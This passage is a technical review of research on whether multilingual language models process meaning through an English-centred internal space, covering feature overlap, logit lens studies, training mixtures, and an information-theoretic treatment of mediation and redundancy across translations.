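The detailed evidence comes from a few short prompts. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. The preference for English output may be common in Claude, but these graphs aren't enough to determine how common it is.

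### How much the active features overlap

To see whether shared features are widespread, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of active features in two versions at a given layer, their overlap is the number of features in both divided by the number in either:

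$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

For example, if an English paragraph activates 100 features, its French translation activates 120, and 60 are shared, the overlap is 60 of 160 distinct features, or 37.5%. The baseline is the same figure for unrelated paragraphs.

Translations shared the most features in the middle layers and few at the beginning and end of the model. According to Anthropic, this overlap was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The increase was especially clear between English and Chinese and between French and Chinese, so similar spelling can't explain it. These results favour a shared space over separate ones, but they don't show whether English is at its centre, and neither do the sentence similarities that Wu and colleagues measured.

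In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Jermyn and Gurnee report that the feature overlap between languages also increases with the length of the text. This could be a flaw in the measure, since features that activate by mistake or track only the position in a text might accumulate and increase the overlap. The model might also represent a passage's meaning more fully as it processes more of the text, and these fuller representations might be more similar across languages.

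To find out which, they compared single sentences from paired English and French paragraphs. Last sentences aren't longer than first ones on average, so length alone should affect both equally. But among translated sentences, the last ones usually overlapped more than the first. Unrelated sentences showed the opposite pattern. Both results are what one would expect if features become more specific to the content as a passage continues, making translations more similar and unrelated texts less similar.

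These findings are preliminary, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the updates like early experiments a colleague mentions at a lab meeting. If the findings hold up, experiments with prompts of a few words, including most of the patching experiments, may underestimate how much languages share. The findings provide no evidence about the role of English.

### Attention heads in English and Chinese

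Attribution graphs don't explain attention, so it helps to study attention heads directly (the units within a layer that each move information in their own way). *The Same But Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compares the heads that models use for the same task in English and Chinese. The model has to complete a text such as "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier research on GPT-2 found a circuit that does this in three steps. Some heads detect that "Susan" occurs twice, others reduce the attention to "Susan", and the last group copies the remaining name.

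Zhang and colleagues found that BLOOM-560M uses nearly the same circuit for this task in English and Chinese. They counted how often each attention head made an important contribution on 50 examples per language. The counts correlated more strongly between the two languages (0.72) than between this task and an unrelated one in English (0.48).

GPT-2, trained on English, and CPM, a Chinese model of the same size and design, also have similar circuits. The two models share no parameters, and neither was trained to handle both languages. Two languages can therefore have matching circuits without sharing any representations, because the same procedure solves the task in both. The result for BLOOM is stronger evidence of sharing, since the model uses the same heads in both languages. But the task only requires copying a name from the prompt, so it doesn't test how the model represents meaning,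 and BLOOM has no dominant language to pivot through.

English marks the past tense on the verb ("walk", "walked"), but Chinese leaves the verb unchanged. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2-0.5B prompts such as "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", where the English answer is "walked" and the Chinese answer repeats the verb. In both languages, the model used an attention head that copies the verb. A head that promotes past-tense forms was often active in English but rarely in Chinese, and the feed-forward networks helped add the past-tense ending only in English.

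If the model internally translated Chinese sentences into English, with English grammar, the past-tense head should also have been active in Chinese. It wasn't, which is some evidence against a strong form of the lexical pivot. However, the head is in one of the last layers, so a model that had used English words earlier might already have been preparing its Chinese answer by then. The model also did poorly on the Chinese version, ranking the right verb first in only 26% of cases.

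### Scoring features by language

Claude's training data and features aren't public, so nobody outside Anthropic can check how the data shaped the features. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied this directly in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* by training smaller models, with 12 and 4 layers, on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the text. They also analysed Llama-3.2-1B. They trained the transcoders on equal amounts of each language, which avoids the doubt about Brinkmann and colleagues' mostly English dictionaries.

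For each feature $f$, they counted the text sequences in each language where the feature was active, and turned the counts into proportions $p_l(f)$. The multilingual score is the entropy of these proportions, divided by its maximum so that it lies between 0 and 1:

$$H(f) = -\frac{1}{\log 5} \sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l(f)\, \log p_l(f)$$

A feature active in only one language scores 0, one whose activity is divided equally between two languages scores 0.43, and one whose activity is divided equally among all five scores 1. Each layer's score is the average across its features, with more weight given to features that are active more often.

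In the 12-layer models, the average was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle and fell again towards the output. Harrasse and colleagues call this curve U-shaped, but it is an upside-down U. Llama-3.2-1B showed a similar pattern, and so did a 12-layer model trained without any English. The 4-layer models had about the same score in every layer. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that the pattern appears only above a certain model size, although the 4-layer models also learned from much simpler text, a collection of children's stories.

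In the attribution graphs, the middle layers contained groups of multilingual features when the next word was a noun or another content word, as in a prompt about the four seasons. When the next word was a preposition, as after "It was a piece", the features mostly remained specific to one language. This agrees with the logit lens results of Schut and colleagues, where function words rarely had an English stage, but it doesn't rely on a judge to match words.

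The score doesn't measure whether a space leans towards English. A feature that is active 60% of the time in English and 10% in each of the other languages still scores 0.76. The rise in the middle layers therefore supports a shared space but doesn't establish whether that space is anchored or neutral. A shared space also formed in the model trained without English, which the English version of the lexical pivot can't explain.

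Harrasse and colleagues also report that features specific to other languages overlapped with English-specific ones by 77% when English was 20% of the training text, and by 84% when it was 90%. They take this as a sign that English acts as an anchor, drawing the other languages towards it. But they define a feature as specific to a language if at least half of the sequences where it is active are in that language, so two languages could share a feature only if those sequences were split exactly in half between them. Overlaps of around 80% aren't possible under that definition, and the figures can't be used as evidence for an English anchor until it is clear what they measure.

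### Features that control the output language

Harrasse and colleagues found a few features in the last layers that are each specific to one language and active very often, some on 50% to 100% of that language's tokens. These features receive information about the language from earlier features and the input tokens, and help turn a shared concept into a word in that language.

To test this, the researchers set the late features for one language to zero and added those for another, using values from a translated prompt. The right word in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking. Getting it to first place usually required changing additional features or trying different strengths, so these features strongly influence the output language but don't determine it alone.

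English had fewer of these shared features than the other languages, both in the models trained on a lot of English and in Llama. Harrasse and colleagues take this to mean that English is the default, much as in Claude. In some graphs from the model trained on 90% English, the late group of English features was missing. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the model doesn't always rely on English for meaning. It may equally mean that no extra features are needed to output English, which would fit an English-anchored space.

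*Latent Mechanisms of Code-Switching in Large Language Models* (ICML 2026) supports the finding in two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. It compares three ways of choosing features in cross-layer transcoders to control the output language, across seven languages. All three worked, but choosing features by how often they are active, as Harrasse and colleagues did, worked best overall.

The output language can also be changed in layers before the late features. Lindsey and colleagues changed it in the first few layers, and *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that Llama-3.2-1B could be steered from English to Spanish in a broad range of early and middle layers. In Qwen-3.5-2B, the same change worked best in two ranges, layers 5–7 and 17–21. These results are compatible with late language features, because those features receive their information from earlier layers and can be affected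 by a change in any of them.

A model can also make unintended language switches, for example by inserting a Chinese word into an English answer. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?*, also from ICML 2026, traces these switches to two interacting processes, one that maintains the target language and one that represents the meaning of the response across languages. Switches tend to happen when the second process becomes too influential and weakens the first. Fine-tuning a very small set of language-related neurons made the switches less common.

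Other studies also link unwanted switching to how models control their output language. Nie, Schmid and Schuetze, in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, locate the failure in the final layers, where the model should move into the target language. Deng, Wan and colleagues, in *SASFT*, found that when a model switches into a language, the features for that language are excessively active. Training models with the help of these features cut unexpected switches by more than half compared with ordinary fine-tuning, across five models and three languages, with little or no loss of performance on other multilingual tasks.

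These findings are easier to explain if a model represents meaning and output language at least partly separately. They favour a shared space, but not clearly one anchored in English. If English is the default, a model that fails to stay in its output language should usually slip into English, even when that language is closer to, say, Spanish. A direct test would be to count which languages models slip into and compare the counts with the amount of each language in their training data.

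## How the training mixture determines the dominant language

Most models tested so far were trained mainly on English text, so the results can't show why English stands out in the middle layers. English itself might be well suited to act as a pivot, or any language that makes up most of the training text might become one. It's also possible that a shared space forms simply because one network has to handle several languages, and that the dominant language only affects how that space is decoded.

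Models with other training mixtures can help separate these explanations. If the pivot is English because of something special about English, it should also appear in the middle layers of a mainly Chinese model. If it is English because English dominates the training data, Chinese should appear there. And if sharing one network is enough to produce a shared space, a model without a dominant language should still have one, though it might not decode as any particular language.

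### A mainly Chinese model and a balanced one

Wu and colleagues used the logit lens to measure how strongly each layer points to each language, first in the Llama models and then in Baichuan-2, which they describe as Chinese-dominant. When Baichuan-2 processed English text, the lens gave mainly Chinese tokens in the intermediate layers and English tokens only in the final layers. This is the reverse of the pattern in Llama, so the intermediate language does not have to be English.

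How much Chinese text is needed to change the dominant language is less clear. Baichuan-2's developers trained it primarily on English and Chinese but have not disclosed the proportions. *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) classifies it as balanced.

BLOOM, whose training mixture is more even, had no clear internal language. In most cases Wu and colleagues inspected by hand, the token closest to the hidden state was a symbol with no clear meaning. BLOOM may still have a shared space, since it also places translations close together. It could also lean towards some language without the logit lens showing it, because the lens works badly on BLOOM in general.

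### Models with two internal languages

Zhong and colleagues studied models in which English competes with one other major language. For Japanese, Chinese, French and Arabic, they chose one model whose developers had started from an English-centred model and continued training it on the other language, and one trained on both languages from the start. These are some of the mixtures:

| Model | English | Other main language | Starting point |
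|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 89.7% | – | From scratch |
| Swallow | 10% | 90% Japanese | Llama-2 |
| LLM-jp-3 | 45.8% | 48.6% Japanese | From scratch |
| Claire-Mistral | 0% | 100% French | Mistral |
| Lucie | 33.3% | 32.1% French | From scratch |
| SambaLingo-Arabic | 25% | 75% Arabic | Llama-2 |
| Jais | 59.0% | 29.4% Arabic | From scratch |

For the adapted models, the percentages cover only the continued training. Swallow was trained on 100 billion tokens in that stage, after Llama-2's 2 trillion. Across both stages, its training text was therefore about 86% English and 4% Japanese.

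The researchers used 166 words and scored each complete answer, not just its first token. They took the lens probability of the first token, fed that token to the model, took the probability of the second, and multiplied the two probabilities. If 準 gets 50% and then 備 gets 80%, the word 準備 ("preparation") scores 40%. This method disadvantages languages whose words the tokenizer splits into many pieces.

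On cloze prompts in the model's main non-English language, the adapted models showed both English and that language, which appeared in fairly early layers. Most of them relied mainly on English. The models trained on both languages from the start used mostly the non-English language and little English. Lucie was the exception, probably because some of the English answers are also French words.

These results fit the idea that the mixture matters, but the language with the largest share of the text isn't always dominant. Jais was trained on twice as much English as Arabic, and Zhong and colleagues don't list it as an exception. Its Arabic answers had low probabilities, though, perhaps because of flawed translations in the test. Cloze prompts are also a weak test of an internal language, since a model that reads Japanese and has to answer in Japanese may stay in Japanese throughout.

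More Japanese in the lens output could also come partly from a better Japanese vocabulary. The lens can only decode into tokens in the model's vocabulary, and developers often add tokens for a language when they add text in it. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, lists vocabularies of 32,000 tokens for Llama-2, 43,176 for Swallow and 96,867 for LLM-jp-v2.0.

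### Japanese between French and Chinese

Translation between two other languages is a better test. When the models translated French "préparation" into Chinese (准备), the lens gave the beginning of the English word in Llama-2's middle layers, the Japanese word 準備 in LLM-jp-3's, and a mixture of both in Swallow's. Neither the source nor the target language was Japanese, so the Japanese must have come from training.

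The internal language also depended on the task. Japanese was more probable in the earlier intermediate layers when the source language was similar to it, and in the later ones when the target language was. In the models trained on both languages, the probability could shift from a language close to the source to one close to the target, and then to the target itself. Zhong and colleagues call this a "Probabilistic Cascade".

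The earlier version of the study found one exception. When Swallow translated between French and Chinese, Japanese was more probable with French as the target than with Chinese, the opposite of what language similarity predicts. The researchers suspected that French–Chinese word pairs in the training text were the cause but could not check.

Spelling could also exaggerate the effect of similarity between Japanese and Chinese. The researchers chose words that Japanese and simplified Chinese write differently, but the Japanese spelling 準備 is also the traditional Chinese one. Some of the apparent Japanese in the middle layers before a Chinese answer could therefore be traditional Chinese. This is unlikely to account for all of it, given how much Japanese LLM-jp-3 was trained on.

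A cascade could appear even if the model doesn't translate into Japanese and then into Chinese. The Japanese word could score highest until the hidden state leans strongly enough towards Chinese, as with "flower" and 花 in the toy example.

Research on programming languages has also found that the language that appears central depends on the task. Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, mapped hidden states for programs into the space of a third programming language and tested how well this matched solutions to the same problem. Many languages worked about equally well as the intermediary for matching code with code, but Ruby and Python worked best for matching English descriptions with code. The experiment imposed the intermediary, so it doesn't show that the models use one themselves.

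### Answers about "our country"

The internal language may also affect the content of an answer. Zhong and colleagues wrote 49 questions whose answers differ between countries, and replaced the country's name with "our country". When asked in Japanese for the official language of "our country", Llama-2 produced tokens meaning "English" in the intermediate layers and "Japanese" in later ones, but finally answered 英語 ("English"). Swallow and LLM-jp-3 shifted towards 日本語 ("Japanese") in much earlier layers and answered correctly.

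With Japanese prompts across the questions, Llama-2 favoured the American answer in most of its middle layers, while the two Japanese models favoured the Japanese answer from earlier layers onward. With English prompts, all three favoured the American answer.

An English pivot could cause this, but so could a lack of Japanese training text, as with the Korean emotion words. Llama-2 may only weakly associate a question in Japanese with Japan.

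### Comparing more multilingual models

English in the middle layers also declines from Llama-2 to Aya-23 to Apertus, which suggests that a more multilingual training mixture weakens the lean toward English. But Bayazit and colleagues could not order the models by the share of English in their training data, because the developers have not fully published the mixtures. They instead ordered them by accuracy on multilingual exam questions, which was 27.7% for Llama-2, 40.1% for Aya-23 and 53.1% for Apertus. The trend therefore links more English in the middle layers to weaker multilingual performance, and the training mixture is only one possible reason for both.

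Training on less English doesn't necessarily keep a model's hidden states in the language of the task. When the Gaussian mixture model placed Apertus's hidden states closest to a language other than the prompt's, that language was almost never English. This pattern doesn't clearly show a single pivot language.

Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, applied the logit lens to 54 translation tasks and found something similar. When Aya-23 translated from English into Chinese, several languages appeared in layers 20 to 27, including Japanese. In Llama-3.1, English led until the final layers. In Chinese-LLaMA-2, a Llama-2 model further trained on Chinese, Chinese led in most layers.

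English was still significantly more probable than other languages in Aya-23, so the balanced training mixture had not removed the model's preference for English. The English-to-Chinese example is not ideal for measuring this preference because the prompt already contained English and the answer was in Chinese. Across all tasks and models, the output language affected the probabilities of 12 of the 13 languages tested, while the input language affected only 7, so the language in the middle layers is not fixed for a given model.

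### Changing only the mixture

Existing models differ in size, tokenizer and amount of training as well as in their mixture, so the effect of the mixture is hard to isolate. Harrasse and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own models. Their 12-layer models differed only in the mixture. They all had 177.6 million parameters, were trained on about 3.55 billion tokens, and used the same tokenizer, which the researchers had built from equal amounts of all five languages. The four languages other than English always had equal shares, which came to 25% each in the model without English.

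The multilingual feature score rose and fell in the same way in all of these models, including the one without English, where it peaked in layers 5 and 6, so the shared space doesn't depend on a dominant language. Harrasse and colleagues call it "a fundamental architectural property", but that claim is too strong because the 4-layer models did not show the pattern.

The mixture still affected what the models could do with the shared space. When asked in Arabic for the opposite of "men", the model trained on 90% English failed to give the right answer, and a group of features for men and women was missing from its attribution graph. The group appeared in Arabic when the English share was 50%. Adding the missing features to the Arabic run restored the right answer, so the rest of the circuit could already use them.

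This could be an effect of too little Arabic rather than too much English. Each model was trained on the same total amount of text, so the one with 90% English had only about 90 million Arabic tokens, compared with about 440 million at 50%. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that, in models with 1.1 billion parameters, raising the English share to as much as 60% did not harm the other languages when the amount of non-English text was held fixed. That makes a shortage of Arabic the more likely explanation, although the experiment measured prediction loss and benchmark scores, not internal features.

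English kept an advantage even in the model trained on 20% of each language, where the features needed for the task were still more active in English than in the other languages. The tokenizer may be partly responsible. Although it was trained on equal amounts of text in each language, it used 1.97 tokens per Arabic word and 1.53 per English word. It also often split Arabic words at points that don't match their meaningful parts, so the early layers had to reassemble them. Some of the apparent effect of dominance may therefore come from how well the tokenizer suits each language.

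*Double Trouble* (2026) tests whether a second language changes how a model represents English. It compares bilingual models of 310 million parameters with English-only models of the same design. In the comparison that controls English exposure most strictly, both kinds train on English for 1,500 steps, using different documents, and the bilingual model trains for another 1,500 steps on its second language. A separate comparison matches the total number of steps. The second language affected the representations of English, which is easier to explain if all the languages shape a common space than if the others are added to a space already formed by English.

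The runs by Harrasse and colleagues can't show whether a language's dominance in the training data causes the middle layers to favor it, because the researchers varied the share of only one language and the multilingual score doesn't measure which language those layers favor. A direct test would train one model on 90% English and another on 90% Chinese, with the same tokenizer, and compare which language their middle layers decode into.

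The models' small size and short training also limit the conclusions. The smallest Llama-2 has about 40 times as many parameters as these models and saw over 500 times as much text. A small network may have to share features because it lacks the capacity for separate ones. The similar curve in Llama-3.2-1B and the greater overlap in larger Claude models make this less of a concern for the shared space. But a bias towards one language could still develop differently in a large model trained on trillions of tokens.

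### How the pattern develops during training

The training mixture of EuroLLM-1.7B, the model that Körner and colleagues studied, changed after 90% of training. Until then, half of the text was English, and most of the parallel texts (the same content in two languages) paired English with another language. After the change, English made up 32.5% of the text, and the parallel texts came from sources that also pair other languages with each other. English can therefore be central to a training set both through its share of the text and as the language that parallel texts pair with the others.

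By the second checkpoint, the model could reliably copy English words. Early in training, it tended to copy even when the prompt asked for a translation. Translation improved in the last phase, especially for languages with little training text, such as Estonian and Finnish. Körner and colleagues suspect that the new parallel texts helped, but the share of high-quality text rose from 9% to 34.4% at the same point, so the improvement can't be attributed to either change alone.

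How well a model translates a language depends on more than that language's share of the training data. EuroLLM's training data included no Welsh, Swahili or Cantonese. The model largely failed to translate Welsh and Swahili but translated Cantonese fairly well, probably because Cantonese resembles Mandarin.

Bayazit and colleagues studied two larger models, OLMo-2-7B and Apertus-8B, at ten checkpoints each, from about 210 billion to 4 trillion training tokens. In OLMo-2, which was trained mainly on English, the mixture model confidently assigned hidden states to one language from the first checkpoint. The logit lens's predictions became more confident over the first 20–30% of this period, and the share of confident pivots it detected rose slowly. So the hidden states differed clearly by language well before the lens readings settled.

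Apertus changed much more abruptly. Between about 20% and 40% of the period (roughly 1 to 1.9 trillion tokens), both probes became much more confident, and the leading language reached a probability of about 90% in the late layers. Bayazit and colleagues don't identify a cause.

Most of the change in both models was in the last quarter of the layers, which prepare the output. Apertus may therefore have learned to commit to an output language at this point, rather than acquired an internal one. The measure doesn't depend on which language leads, so a rise in confidence doesn't show that English became more dominant.

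Bayazit and colleagues found only modest differences between base models and their instruction-tuned versions, with little systematic shift towards English. The differences between checkpoints were considerably larger. They had expected instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, to strengthen English, which is plausible because its examples are often less multilingual than the original training text. The effect may have been small because instruction tuning usually involves far less text than the original training. Swallow's 100 billion tokens of mostly Japanese text did bring Japanese into the middle layers, but did not displace English.

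## What the redundancy condition requires, and when an intermediary language breaks it

Which language appears in the middle layers depends at least partly on the training data. Whether that language prevents the others from sharing concepts is a separate question. The redundancy condition makes this question precise by requiring that each language alone be enough to determine a concept. A model that reaches every French concept through English can still meet the condition, as long as the conversion to English doesn't lose information needed to determine the concept.

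### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents who make the same predictions about some observations but may explain them with different *latent variables*, meaning unobserved variables such as the bias of a coin. They ask when one agent can be certain that the other's latent variables determine its own.

To apply this to languages, pick a message at random and have translators write it in $n$ languages. Call the versions $X_1, \dots, X_n$, and let $\Lambda$ be something about the message, such as what it says about a flower. *Mediation* requires the versions to be independent once $\Lambda$ is known:

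$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid \lambda) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid \lambda)$$

For example, if $\Lambda$ is the full meaning of the message, the French translator's choice between two synonyms should reveal nothing further about the Chinese version. With two versions, the mediation error is the information they still share when $\Lambda$ is known:

$$I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) = H(X_1 \mid \Lambda) - H(X_1 \mid X_2, \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}}$$

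*Redundancy* requires each version on its own to determine $\Lambda$, up to some remaining uncertainty:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_i) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } i$$

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, a picture of a bicycle is cut into small patches. If any patch is enough to tell the bicycle's colour, the colour is redundant over the patches. A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions, exactly or approximately. The temperature of a gas is one, because it can be determined from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and distant chunks are practically independent once the temperature is known.

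The redundancy condition sets the same limit on uncertainty for every language, but it doesn't require the languages to be equally good. Suppose the English version leaves 0.05 bits of uncertainty about a concept, the French version 0.1 and the Swahili version 0.6. The concept is then redundant over all three with $\epsilon = 0.6$, but not with $\epsilon = 0.5$, because the Swahili version exceeds that limit. English can therefore have a large advantage without violating the condition, as long as the weakest language leaves at most $\epsilon$ bits of uncertainty.

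Wentworth and Lorell mention communication between people from different cultures as a motivation, but they don't apply their theorems to multilingual models. The treatment of translations as the observations, the extension to hidden states, and the worked cases below are inferences from their definitions.

### Why a mediator determines whatever is redundant

Their central theorem connects the two conditions. Suppose one variable $M$ mediates between two texts, and another variable $R$ is redundant over them. Then $M$ nearly determines $R$:

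$$H(R \mid M) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + \epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2$$

where $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are the redundancy errors for the two texts. The idea is that anything the two texts have in common has to pass through $M$. Both texts contain $R$, so $R$ must have passed through $M$ too.

Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams, adding a copy of $R$ to each text at the cost of that text's redundancy error. The same result follows from a few lines of information theory:

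1. Split the uncertainty about $R$ into a part that the first text resolves and a part that it doesn't:
$$H(R \mid M) = I(R; X_1 \mid M) + H(R \mid M, X_1)$$
The last term is at most $\epsilon_1$, because knowing $M$ as well as $X_1$ can't increase the average uncertainty about $R$.
2. Bring in the second text. The pair $(R, X_2)$ shares at least as much information with $X_1$ as $R$ does alone, so
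$$I(R; X_1 \mid M) \le I(X_2; X_1 \mid M) + I(R; X_1 \mid M, X_2)$$
3. The first term on the right is the mediation error, which is at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$. The second can't exceed the uncertainty about $R$ that remains after seeing $X_2$, which is at most $\epsilon_2$. Adding up the three errors gives the bound.

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median of the first batch (whether most flips were heads) is almost redundant, because the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. Using the larger error for both batches, the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. Counting the errors separately lowers this bound to 0.058 bits, since the first batch determines its own median exactly.

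When there are more than two languages, the theorem can be applied to just two of them. If English and French both convey a concept well, every variable that mediates between them has to contain it, however poor the Swahili version is. A poor Swahili version only means that the concept isn't redundant over all three languages.

The theorem guarantees that if a concept is a natural latent, any other variable that mediates between the texts determines it, so an agent with different latent variables can still recover it. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that a mediating concept must be redundant if every such agent is guaranteed to be able to recover it. One agent might use the French text itself as its latent variable, which counts as a mediator because nothing can make the French text more predictable once it is known. The French text must then determine the concept, and by the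 same argument so must the Chinese text.

### Texts, wiring and hidden states

The conditions describe only the joint distribution of messages and translations, so someone could in principle check them without running a language model. If two models with different internals read the same texts, the redundancy errors of those texts are the same for both.

In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) trained small models on English text written in up to eight artificial "languages", which differed only in the numbers assigned to the tokens. In the second language, for instance, every token number is higher by the size of the vocabulary. Any version determines the text exactly, so the redundancy errors of the distribution are zero, but the models still learned the versions largely as separate tasks. A model with 41.9 million parameters needed five times as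 many training steps with eight versions as with one to reach the same prediction loss.

Howe and Wingate also gave the models two versions of the same text, one after the other. The models learned to translate almost perfectly, but this usually didn't improve their other predictions. Those predictions did improve once there were eight versions, or six with a training penalty on large weights. When the researchers gave each token the same starting vector in every version, the disadvantage disappeared, which showed that a shared solution existed but ordinary training hadn't reached it.

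Howe and Wingate use "redundancy" differently, to mean that a model stores the same structure several times. Duplicate storage doesn't break Wentworth and Lorell's condition, because a model with complete French and Chinese copies of a concept could recover it perfectly from either language. The condition also doesn't require languages to represent a concept with the same features. In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) found that Gemma-2-9B-IT represents informal language largely through language-specific features, with a small core shared by English, Hebrew and Russian, but informality could still be fully recoverable from each language.

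To ask about a model, replace each text with the hidden states that it produces at a chosen layer:

$$H(\Lambda \mid h(X_i)) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } i$$

The hidden states come from the text alone, so they can't contain more information about $\Lambda$ than the text does. A pivot that discarded some of that information would make the left side larger than $H(\Lambda \mid X_i)$.

Taken literally, though, this definition leaves a pivot almost nothing to break. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that for standard transformers of the kind discussed here, different prompts produce different hidden states with probability one. This holds at random initialisation and after any finite number of ordinary training steps. The final state at the last position identifies the whole prompt. Since the model computes that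 state from the states of any earlier layer, those must identify the prompt too. The uncertainty about $\Lambda$ given all the states of a layer is therefore the same as given the text:

$$H(\Lambda \mid h(X_i)) = H(\Lambda \mid X_i)$$

They also looked for collisions, comparing about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each model. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest states at the last position were 0.129 apart, far above the collision threshold of one millionth. The prompts were mostly English text and computer code, so this wasn't a multilingual test, but the proof applies to any sequence of tokens. They could also reconstruct 20-token prompts exactly from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small.

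A middle layer therefore can't contain only an English translation. If it did, two French sentences with the same English translation would produce identical hidden states, which the theorem rules out. But the difference between them might be tiny, or in a form that the later layers can't use. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes the general problem of recovering the input as having a single correct answer that is hard to compute efficiently.

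For a pivot to lose anything, "lost" therefore has to mean "not usable". One way to define this is to choose a limited set of readers $\mathcal{R}$, such as all linear classifiers, and take the average uncertainty left by the best of them:

$$H_{\mathcal{R}}(\Lambda \mid h) = \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 r(\Lambda \mid h)\big]$$

Here $r(\Lambda \mid h)$ is the probability that reader $r$ assigns to the true value. A limited reader can't do better than an unlimited one, so $H_{\mathcal{R}}$ is never smaller than $H$. If a simple classifier can recover a concept from every language, the concept is redundant and the theorem applies. If the classifier fails, the information may still be in the representations. The theorem's conclusion also uses ordinary uncertainty, so it guarantees that a mediator contains the concept but not that a limited reader can extract it.

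Braun (2026), in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, found examples of classifier accuracy both understating and overstating a feature's effect on a model's output. The study gave TinySwallow-1.5B, a small Japanese model, prompts that differed in one contextual feature. When that feature was the identity of a sentence's unstated subject, a linear classifier on the last prompt token did no better than chance. Yet changing the context changed the model's preferred continuation in 77% of items, so the classifier missed information that affected the output. For indirect refusals, the classifier was 95% accurate, but the preferred continuation changed in only 43% of items. Braun attributes that mismatch to test items that confounded politeness with the length of the continuation.

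### A shift towards English that loses nothing

Hidden states can lean towards English without losing any information. In the toy example from the earlier sections, subtracting 2 from the language entry of every state turns (3, 2) into (3, 0), which raises the logit lens's probability for "flower" from 27% to 95%. Anyone who knows about the shift can reverse it by adding 2, so for a fixed shift $a$

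$$H(\Lambda \mid h + a) = H(\Lambda \mid h)$$

This holds for every $\Lambda$ and for any reversible change, including rotations and rescalings. The shift could differ between languages, because the redundancy condition applies to each language separately.

Some irreversible changes are harmless too. If the model set every language entry to −1, the lens would favour English for every positive concept entry. No one could recover the original language entry, but the concept entry would be unchanged. The loss would matter only if $\Lambda$ included the language of the text.

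Redundancy therefore can't be judged by whether English appears in the lens output. For example, the states for Swahili text could decode as Swahili in every layer and still convey the concept badly.

### A faithful translation into English

Even if the model replaced a French text with an English translation and kept nothing else, redundancy could still hold. This assumption is much stronger than the evidence supports.

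Let $R$ be anything that every language determines exactly, with English as one of the languages. Then $R$ is a function of the French text and also a function of the English text:

$$R = f_{\text{fr}}(X_{\text{fr}}) = f_{\text{en}}(X_{\text{en}})$$

A translation $T$ is faithful here if it preserves $R$, so that $f_{\text{en}}(T(X_{\text{fr}})) = f_{\text{fr}}(X_{\text{fr}})$. The model can then read $R$ from the translation just as it would from an English original. In the "fleur" prompt, "flower" is enough to identify the concept, so the model can write 花. The translation loses nothing that French shares with all the other languages, because English can also express all of that.

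Similarly, in the approximate case, if English originals leave 0.05 bits of uncertainty about a concept and the translations are as informative as the originals, the French input also leaves 0.05 bits. A perfect pivot would leave as much uncertainty for every language as for English. That could be more than reading the French directly would leave, since a translation can't contain more information about the message than the text it came from.

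So an English pivot can damage redundancy only through errors. It can also lose content that English doesn't express, but that content was never redundant across a set of languages that includes English.

### When French and German share something English lacks

French speakers choose between "tu" and "vous", and German speakers between "du" and "Sie", depending on how formal the relationship is. English pronouns no longer mark this distinction. *Identifying Context-Dependent Translations for Evaluation Set Production* (2023) gives the example "Where are you?", which could be "Où es-tu?" or "Où êtes-vous?" in French.

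In an idealised version, formal and informal address are equally likely, the French and German pronouns always agree, and the English text contains no clue. (Real usage is less tidy. For one thing, "vous" is also the plural.) Call the form of address $B$. The French and German texts each determine $B$, whereas the English text leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The theorem then gives

$$1 = H(B \mid X_{\text{en}}) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 0 + 0$$

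The mediation error of the English text must therefore be at least 1 bit. The French and German sentences share information that the English text lacks, so the English text doesn't mediate between them. A model that kept only "Where are you?" would have to guess between "du" and "Sie", even though the French sentence shows which one is correct.

Translation systems with an explicit pivot make exactly the assumption that fails here. *Neural Machine Translation with Pivot Languages* (2016) describes how such systems treat the pivot sentence $z$ as a latent variable between the source sentence $x$ and the target sentence $y$:

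$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\, P(y \mid z)$$

The last factor depends on $z$ but not on $x$, so the formula assumes the mediation condition, which is that the source adds no information once the English sentence is known.

A latent variable for all three languages can leave out the form of address or include it:

| Latent variable | Mediation error | Redundancy error, French | Redundancy error, German | Redundancy error, English |
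|---|---|---|---|---|
| The message without the form of address | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The message with the form of address | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |

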